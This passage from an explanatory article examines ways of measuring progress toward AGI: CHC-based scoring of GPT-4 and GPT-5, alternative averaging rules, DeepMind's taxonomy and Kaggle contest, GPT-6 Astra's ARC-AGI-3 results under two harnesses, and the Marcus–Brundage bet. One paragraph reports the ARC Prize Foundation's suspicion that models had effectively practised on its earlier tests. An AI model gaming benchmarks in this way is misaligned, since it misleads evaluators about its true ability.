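The size of a drop also depends on how many steps the task has. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that leading models such as GPT-5 still make mistakes when they add long numbers in base 10, often by carrying when two digits add up to 9 or failing to carry when they add up to 10. If a model gets each of these borderline carries wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability

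(1 − p)ⁿ.

With 20 such carries and an error rate of 2%, it would get 67% of sums right. If an unfamiliar rule raised the error rate to 5%, it would get only 36% right. A slightly less reliable step can cause a large drop in accuracy on a long task, which may explain some of the losses on long programs.

Repeated attempts can help distinguish slips from a missing procedure, because a model that slips at random should get most problems right in at least some attempts, while a model with the wrong rule will keep giving the same wrong answer. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a set of addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. But in the policy study,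 taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so most of those errors were consistent and more attempts would not have fixed them.

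## A definition of AGI on which GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage

Each of the tests so far covers one ability or a few. Using such tests to judge whether a system is AGI requires deciding which abilities count, how much weight each gets, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes these decisions explicitly. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

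The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who proposed the film test, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the scores. Their definition covers only mental abilities, so it excludes physical skills. It also excludes economic value, which is central to OpenAI's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent.

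### Ten abilities with ten points each

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. When many people take many different tests, some of the scores tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find these groups of scores, and they interpret each group as a broad ability, such as working memory. CHC theory combines more than a century of such studies. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

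Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each of them ten points, so that the total would reward breadth.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
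| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the user's grocery list | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
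| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from images and sound, for which GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. The retrieval score includes points for avoiding made-up facts, and both models got none of them. One question in that category is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, although he never fought one.

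The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone can try the tasks on a system and judge the results. This makes the definition harder to saturate or for a company to train for than an ordinary benchmark. However, two graders may disagree, and the scores are coarse because they are given in whole points. A score of 100% means mastery of every task, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably score lower.

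### Where the three abilities fall

The paper places memory for events under long-term memory storage and describes it as the ability to recall specific experiences with their context. One example is a question about what the user and the model discussed with somebody the day before. Three of the ten storage points cover event recall together with recalling the gist of stories and films.

The definition puts questions about long videos, such as who took credit for a levitation in the film *Wicked*, under working memory. These questions and three other visual tasks, such as remembering a collection of images, are worth four points in total, and GPT-5 got one. The same question about the film would test memory storage if it were asked a week later instead of right after the film. Judging whether a clip is physically possible, as in IntPhys 2, comes under a third ability, visual processing.

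The definition does not list counterfactual reasoning as a separate ability. The closest abilities it lists are deduction and induction, which are part of on-the-spot reasoning. If a question gives Ines's value of U, the unobserved factor, a system can use deduction to work out what she would have scored without tutoring. But no listed ability specifically requires Pearl's step of abduction, in which the system has to infer U itself. A system could therefore score 100% without reliably answering counterfactual questions, and learning to answer them might not raise a system's score.

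The scoring also limits how much the other two abilities can change the total. If a new version of GPT-5 earned all three points for event, story and film recall and all four for visual working memory, it would gain six points and score 63%. Some of those six points would be for other skills.

### Capability contortions

GPT-5's zero for storage may seem harsh, because assistants could already answer many questions about earlier chats from saved notes.

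Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds can make a system look more general than it is. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system relies on a strength to cover a serious weakness. Their main example is using a huge context window, a form of working memory, in place of long-term storage. A programmer might put an entire codebase into the window at the start of every session. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention and does not scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

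Hendrycks and colleagues' other example is retrieval. A search tool helps a model invent fewer facts, but they think it hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably access the knowledge in its own weights, and it has no lasting, up-to-date record of its experiences. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module, such as a set of LoRA weights, that continually changes as the system learns.

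The LongMemEval results support part of this argument, since GPT-4o did worse with a full chat history than with only the relevant sessions. It is less clear why effective notes should score zero. A model with good notes could recall a grocery list from last week, which is one of the storage tasks. The zero therefore seems to reflect a view about what memory is, as well as GPT-5's performance.

A practical reason for that view is that a workaround may fail on long tasks that a real memory could handle, so counting it could make AGI seem closer than it is. But whether notes fail in this way has to be tested, and the answer may change as memory programs improve.

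### How the averaging rule changes the result

GPT-5's total is an arithmetic mean, so a point gained in any ability raises it by one percentage point. This conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%, but they warn that it would still suffer from a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

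A geometric mean gives more weight to low scores than an arithmetic mean does. For ten scores, it is the tenth root of their product. If two abilities both score 50%, either mean is 50%, but if they score 100% and 0%, the arithmetic mean is still 50% while the geometric mean is 0%.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because of its zero for storage. If it earned one point there and nothing else changed, the geometric mean would be

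(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.49.

The table shows how GPT-5's total, in percent, changes as memory storage improves. The last column uses the harmonic mean, which is stricter still and divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals.

| Points for memory storage | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 58 | 49 | 37 |
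| 3 | 60 | 54 | 49 |
| 10 | 67 | 61 | 55 |

The first point for storage barely changes the total with an arithmetic mean. With a geometric mean, that point raises the total from 0% to 49%, and the other nine points together raise it only to 61%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for a stricter rule than the arithmetic mean, on the grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area. The proposed measure uses a family of averages. For scores s₁ to s₁₀ and a number p,

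M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

This is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

A single zero would make M(p) zero or undefined for half of this range, so Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth. As a result, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% instead of 0. A replacement a thousand times smaller would roughly halve that figure, and one a thousand times larger would roughly double it.

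Fourati also simulates a future model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. When the formula is applied to the published scores, this change raises the overall score from 24% to about 54%, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 60%. A company could therefore describe the same improvement as either 3 or 30 points of progress towards AGI.

The stricter rule also has problems. If GPT-5 earned a tenth of a point for storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 39%. The total would therefore depend mostly on whether a grader decided that the model had no memory or almost none, which is hard to judge by hand.

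The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities, because a longer list gives a system more chances to score zero on something. GPT-5 got seven of the ten points for reasoning but missed the single point for adaptation, the ability to infer a hidden rule from feedback. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within this category, weighted by the points for each skill, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%.

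Fourati supports the new measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two different scales to match. Another version of GPT-5 scored about 10% on the same test.

The amnesic patient K.C. shows why neither rule is fully satisfactory. He could store very little new information, and an arithmetic mean would understate how much that limited him. But he kept his general knowledge and many of his skills, so it would be strange to call his general intelligence almost zero.

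### Abilities that support one another

A deeper objection is that a checklist leaves out how abilities depend on one another, and changing the average does not fix this. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that intelligence consists of a set of abilities together with the processes that keep them working under strain. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under stress may rely more on long-term knowledge. Philosophers of science call a set of properties held together in this way a homeostatic property cluster. Biological species are the standard example, because reproduction and shared ancestry keep their members' traits together.

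Reynolds draws two conclusions from this. One is that an ability should have more weight if others depend on it. A slow system can still learn and reason, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience, however fast it is.

Reynolds then proposes illustrative weights, based mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Memory storage gets 7%, down from 10% under equal weights, while reasoning gets 14% and speed gets 6%. These weights would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, although its lack of memory was the reason for the objection.

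The problem probably comes from using data about people. Nearly everyone in those studies could store new memories, so we can learn little from the data about what happens when that ability is missing. Experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on its other abilities would be more useful, and Reynolds suggests updating the weights once such results exist.

The other conclusion is that a single test is not enough, because a score may disappear when the session ends. Reynolds would teach a system something new, check that it had learned it, and test it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days without tools. Each later score is divided by the first, and the results are averaged. If a system performed a new procedure with 80% accuracy on the first day and then with 60%, 40% and 40%, its retention would be

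(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.58.

Reynolds also suggests measuring contortions by testing a system with its usual aids, with weakened aids and with none. In an invented example, one system's score falls from 80% to 45% and then 20%, so its aids were replacing an ability it lacked. Another system's score falls from 80% to 70% and then 65%, so its aids were adding to an ability it already had.

This gives the term a clearer meaning, but the test may be too harsh on components that are built into a system. A person without a working hippocampus would also do very badly on memory tests, and nobody would conclude that the hippocampus is only a crutch. The important question for a user is whether the component will be available when the system needs it.

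Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another. They note that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and that some of their tasks test several abilities at once. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. Scoring the abilities separately still helps to locate a weakness, even if we can learn little from the total score about how the whole system works.

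### Whether human test theory fits machines

CHC theory is based on differences among people. A psychologist can learn a good deal about someone's working memory from a few short tasks, because people who do well on one tend to do well on others. This may not be true of models, so a test of a broad ability in people may measure only a narrow skill in a model. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for working memory with text and none for working memory with sound.

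Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately. But they still model those abilities on human ones, with ten points for hearing and ten for speed. Someone deaf from birth might lose most of the points for hearing, but few people would take that as evidence against their general intelligence.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also start from human psychology but concede that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. They expect machines to have abilities that people lack. Some systems, for example, already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

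The main defence of the definition is that people are the only known example of general intelligence. If AGI means AI that matches people, tests for it have to include what people can do. This is a good reason to compare machines with people, but it does not show that the ten CHC categories are the right way to divide a machine's abilities. Researchers could check by applying factor analysis to many AI systems' scores and seeing whether similar groups appeared.

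### DeepMind's taxonomy and its contest

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own list has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
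- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

The definition lists episodic memory under memory and video understanding under perception. Counterfactual reasoning again has no entry. The closest entries are reasoning about cause and effect, under problem solving, and abductive reasoning, or finding the most likely explanation for an observation.

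Researchers would give a system private tasks that were not in its training data, and an outside party would check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperformed.

The result is a profile of ten scores without a total, which avoids the choice between averages. But Burnell and colleagues also say a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is close to Fourati's strictest rule, which counts only the lowest score.

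One of their milestones is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. This is a higher standard than it may sound. If the faculties were unrelated, the proportion of people who met it would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

In people, strengths tend to go together, so the real proportion would be higher, but most people would still not qualify.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also treat memory differently. They want to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge its memory by how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. An assistant with a good set of notes could therefore earn credit for episodic memory. They warn that a system that can search the internet may answer a history question without remembering anything, so they would decide which tools to allow for each test and give people the same ones.

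The paper does not score any real systems, and its sample profiles are hypothetical. To get the missing tests built, DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five areas with the largest gaps. The contest accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April, with results due on 1 June. No track covered memory, perception or reasoning, so the contest did not directly address episodic memory, video understanding or counterfactual reasoning. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by another entrant, describes the aim as separating reasoning about new problems from recall of training data.

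*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, an entry that won a prize for executive functions. It consists of simple games in which something changes partway through. In one set, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and then the goal changes. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, determined that it could not finish its farm in time but kept building it.

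In the other set, the player has three creatures and must find out which ones do well against the opponent's. The model Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn, then spent about ten turns checking worse ones. The rules had reversed by the time it committed to a plan. Five human testers found these games trivial, but five people are far too few for the kind of human baseline DeepMind wants.

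The winning designer cautions that a model's score depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model's ability, and that there is little evidence that success in such games predicts success at real work. For people, psychologists have decades of research linking test scores to job performance.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of any real system since the contest. The older definition has no recent scores either. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for it still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja, one of the paper's authors, has made a forecast from those scores. Fourati has applied the coherence measure to newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used 17 other benchmarks instead of the ten abilities. If somebody rescored the leading models of late 2026, their memory storage scores would depend heavily on whether saved notes counted.

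## ARC-AGI-3 and the AGI claims of September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games built around abilities that AI seemed to lack. When it came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.50%. On 3 September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Within days, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived.

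### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In its two earlier tests, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the new test, in which a system has to learn a game by playing it.

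The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. It isn't told what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to discover which shape it controls, how the patrols move and what ends the level.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from text would be of little use. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level of each game is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, lists memory among the new abilities the games would require. A player who forgets what a switch did on level 2 has to waste moves relearning it on level 4.

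Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person could solve them all.

### Scoring by the number of moves

If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system's score for the level is

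(h/a)².

Here h is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as h scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A system that takes fewer actions than h earns a small bonus, but no game can score more than 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a system matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is

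(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.25,

or 25%, although it completed three of the five levels.

Only actions in the game count toward the score. A system can do any amount of reasoning between moves, so the score measures how much experience it needs to learn a game, not how much computation.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50% after the foundation revised its figures in April. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to the foundation. Astra scored 62.7% in September, about twice as high.

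These scores come from 55 private games, separate from the 25 that the foundation has published. The foundation keeps them private because it suspects that companies' models had in effect practised for its earlier tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the code that those tests use to match numbers to colours, although its prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the code. A company could also generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones so that such training would help less, but the published results do not show whether Astra had such practice.

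Systems that anyone can download remain far behind. The foundation also runs a Kaggle contest with another 55 private games, where entries have no network access and so cannot use a model like Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 in that contest.

That paper also argues that perception, rather than planning, limits systems on ARC-AGI-3. If so, part of the rise in scores may come from models getting better at reading a grid of numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view, because Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers at Duke University gave it a specially built harness. The model could evidently read that grid. But one game is weak evidence about the rest, and on another game the model still scored 0.0% with the same harness.

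### Why Astra had two scores

The second score, 99.9%, came from a different way of managing Astra's memory. Each move in a game is a new request to the model. Before it answers, the model reasons in text that the testers cannot see. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, this reasoning is lost by the next move, and the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long, a process developers call compaction.

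Suppose Astra works out on move 12 that a patrol reverses direction every third turn, but writes down only the patrol's position. Under the Standard harness, it has to work out the pattern again on move 13, whereas with the adapter it can continue from its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons. They are percentages.

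| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between scores with and without the adapter ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it, so keeping its earlier work mattered more than reasoning longer about each move. In games Astra solved under both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, as one would expect if it no longer had to repeat itself. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from preserving the reasoning and how much from compaction.

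People disagree about which figure to use. Critics object that other developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing companies or measuring progress since March. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, which Astra has not done.

On the other hand, the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they played under. It also differs from the Duke harness, which greatly improved the score in one game and made no difference in another. An average of 99.9% over 55 games means that Astra played almost perfectly in all of them, which would be hard to do with tricks that suit only a few. The higher figure therefore seems a reasonable measure of what the whole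 system can do in games of this kind.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before large companies took up the term, argues that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for simple queries. ARC-AGI-3 does not penalise systems for the amount of training data or computing power they use.

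The result also provides little evidence about memory over longer periods. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* counts Astra's play as self-learning, but only within one session, because what Astra learned was lost when the run ended.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of the GPT-6 Astra launch briefing on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing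 term", according to Information Age.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more definite, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and noting that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

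Huang had said earlier in the year that AGI existed. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he defined it then as an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. In September he gave no definition, so it is unclear what he thought had changed.

ARC Prize had a different commercial interest in the result, since a famous score brings attention to its test, but it was more cautious than either man. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-world situations lack. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test covers one specific part of intelligence. He expected people to find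 trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which has links to a long-running research conference and journal on AGI, tried to check the claims against existing tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It therefore compares Astra's results with proposed tests going back to Turing's imitation game, including whether a machine can produce something its designers cannot explain and whether it can do ordinary jobs.

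Its main finding is that nobody has directly tested Astra on several abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence, although it has results in reasoning, computer use, software, science and professional work. The existing results are also uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate work with many steps.

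The comparison also shows why the achievements of different systems should not be combined when judging one of them. In the same week, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had helped to formalise and check it. Even if the proof is right, it shows what OpenAI's systems can do together, whereas Huang's claim was about Astra.

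### The argument that AGI already existed

Some academics had concluded before Astra that AGI existed. Earlier in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, published a commentary in *Nature* arguing that current language models have general intelligence. Erika Johnson explains their reasoning in an article for the university.

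They begin with what general intelligence does not require. No person knows everything or can do every mental task, so a machine should not have to either. It need not work like a human brain or surpass people. It also does not need a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking kept his intelligence after losing almost all movement.

They then describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, the next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that leading models meet the first two levels and that hardly any person meets the third. They conclude that if we credit individual people with general intelligence on this kind of evidence, we should credit the models too.

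In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this confuses success on tests with general intelligence. The term originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, including new ones. They think current systems fall short because these systems lack persistent goals, have trouble with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

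They also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. The example is a good warning against relying on a single test, but it is less effective against the whole commentary, because the models can do a great many things and the pigeons could do only one. The reply also cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition concerns what the agent does, regardless of how it does it.

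Astra's result weakens part of the reply. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors wrote that little can often be learned from high scores about how a system copes with novelty or changing objectives, but ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar games with unstated objectives. The result mostly doesn't address their other complaints, about long tasks and reliance on human help, since people typically finished or gave up on a game in under ten minutes.

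The four San Diego academics set a standard with few memory requirements. GPT-5 might pass their first two levels even though it received zero for memory storage under the scored definition.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus answers such claims with a list of things he thinks an AGI should be able to do. The list comes from his bet with Miles Brundage and includes the film test. Brundage wins if judges they both accept decide that AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The two agreed that this would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

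Marcus and Brundage say four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts and four test the limits of the most capable people. They do not say which tasks belong to which group, but the list seems to follow that order.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
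| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

Some adaptation to each task is allowed, but the winning entry can't be ten completely separate systems. This rule reflects the same worry that the AGI Society raised about crediting Astra with another model's proof.

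The odds are ten to one. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, while Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. If these were ordinary gambling stakes, Brundage would break even only if his chance of winning were

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%.

But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence in 2024 and should not be read as a careful forecast by either man.

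Neither side had won by late 2026. In early September, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted on the forum page *On Progress Toward AGI*). The judges do not appear to have ruled on any task since then. The lack of successes may be partly because nobody seems to have tested AI on most of the tasks under the conditions of the bet.

Astra is probably closest on two of them. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is direct evidence about learning new games, but "almost any" video game would include fast three-dimensional ones, which are very different from a turn-based grid. Its reported work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to formalising mathematics, but the amended terms for that task suggest 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas, so one proof would not be enough.

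### What Marcus conceded and what he disputed

In August, before Astra's release, Marcus suggested in *Two critical updates re* that it might be only an incremental advance, partly because a mathematician at Anthropic had reproduced half of OpenAI's announced mathematical results within a day using a model already on sale. He also wrote that he would be surprised if Astra could do even five of the ten tasks.

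On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) conceded more in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepting that Astra looked like a genuine advance and calling its ARC-AGI-3 result great and impressive. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and Astra wrote itself notes of that kind. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

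These notes partly support Marcus. They show that explicit descriptions help a system plan, but a neural network can write such descriptions without any symbolic component in its design. OpenAI has also published little about how Astra works, which Marcus himself complains about.

He still disputes that Astra is AGI. For him, the key question is how robustly it can model a new situation, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. Marcus explains why in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. Software can check mathematics and code automatically, and companies can generate endless practice problems with known answers, but neither is true of military strategy, for example. Marcus's argument would also apply to ARC-AGI-3, since a program can detect when a player has won and a company could produce more such games.

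Some later evidence fits his prediction. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what its user wanted. The original Astra had been very good at finding unstated goals in the games, which suggests that inferring a puzzle's goal and inferring a person's wishes may be quite different skills. The evidence is weak, because it is one reviewer's summary of mostly negative feedback on a different version.

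### Whether the bar is too high

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It points out that he helped write the scored definition of AGI but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The arithmetic supports this complaint, because even a system that did all six of the easier tasks would need two of the four hardest to reach eight. Very few people, if any, could write all of a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay, expert legal briefs and flawless software. Writing obituaries seems like an ordinary task, but they must now match those in the *New York Times*.

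However, under the bet, eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but fewer would not necessarily show its absence. A system could lose the bet for Brundage and still match most people at most things. Marcus therefore has a poor argument against Huang if he relies on the hardest tasks, but a better one if AI also fails the four that ordinary adults can do. Judging those four separately would be more informative about human-level ability than the final count.

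An earlier version of the bet, which Marcus (2022) offered to Elon Musk for $100,000, was closer to that standard. It required passing three of five tasks. These included understanding films, understanding novels and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so an ordinary adult could have passed. Marcus and Brundage dropped the cooking task because they did not want the result to depend on robots.

There is also a case for comparing AI with people who are good at each task. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra, Todd notes that employers hire specialists, not randomly chosen people, and that a 2023 Google DeepMind definition uses the median skilled person as its standard for competent AGI. That standard is still well below Pulitzer or Nobel calibre. Forrester's standard, however, may be too low, because its first stage of AGI requires little generality and covers software that works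 within a specific domain under close supervision.

ARC Prize may soon face the same difficulty. Its tests have so far used tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and a successor, ARC-AGI-4, is not due until early 2027, according to Alberto in *GPT-6 Astra*. The abilities ARC Prize is considering for future tests include open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Few people could do well on a test of either, so a low score would no longer show that a machine lacks an ability ordinary people have.

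## Whether a gain on one ability is evidence of general progress

Toby Walsh objected to the claims about Astra, arguing that ARC-AGI-3 covers one specific part of intelligence. The same is true of every test described so far, from recalling the events of a book to working out what a student would have scored without tutoring. How much this matters depends on how abilities are connected. A gain on a narrow test is a sign of progress everywhere if a single underlying ability drives them all, but only on that test and perhaps a few like it if developers have to build each ability separately.

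### Scores that rise together

The main argument for reading a single gain broadly has two premises and a conclusion:

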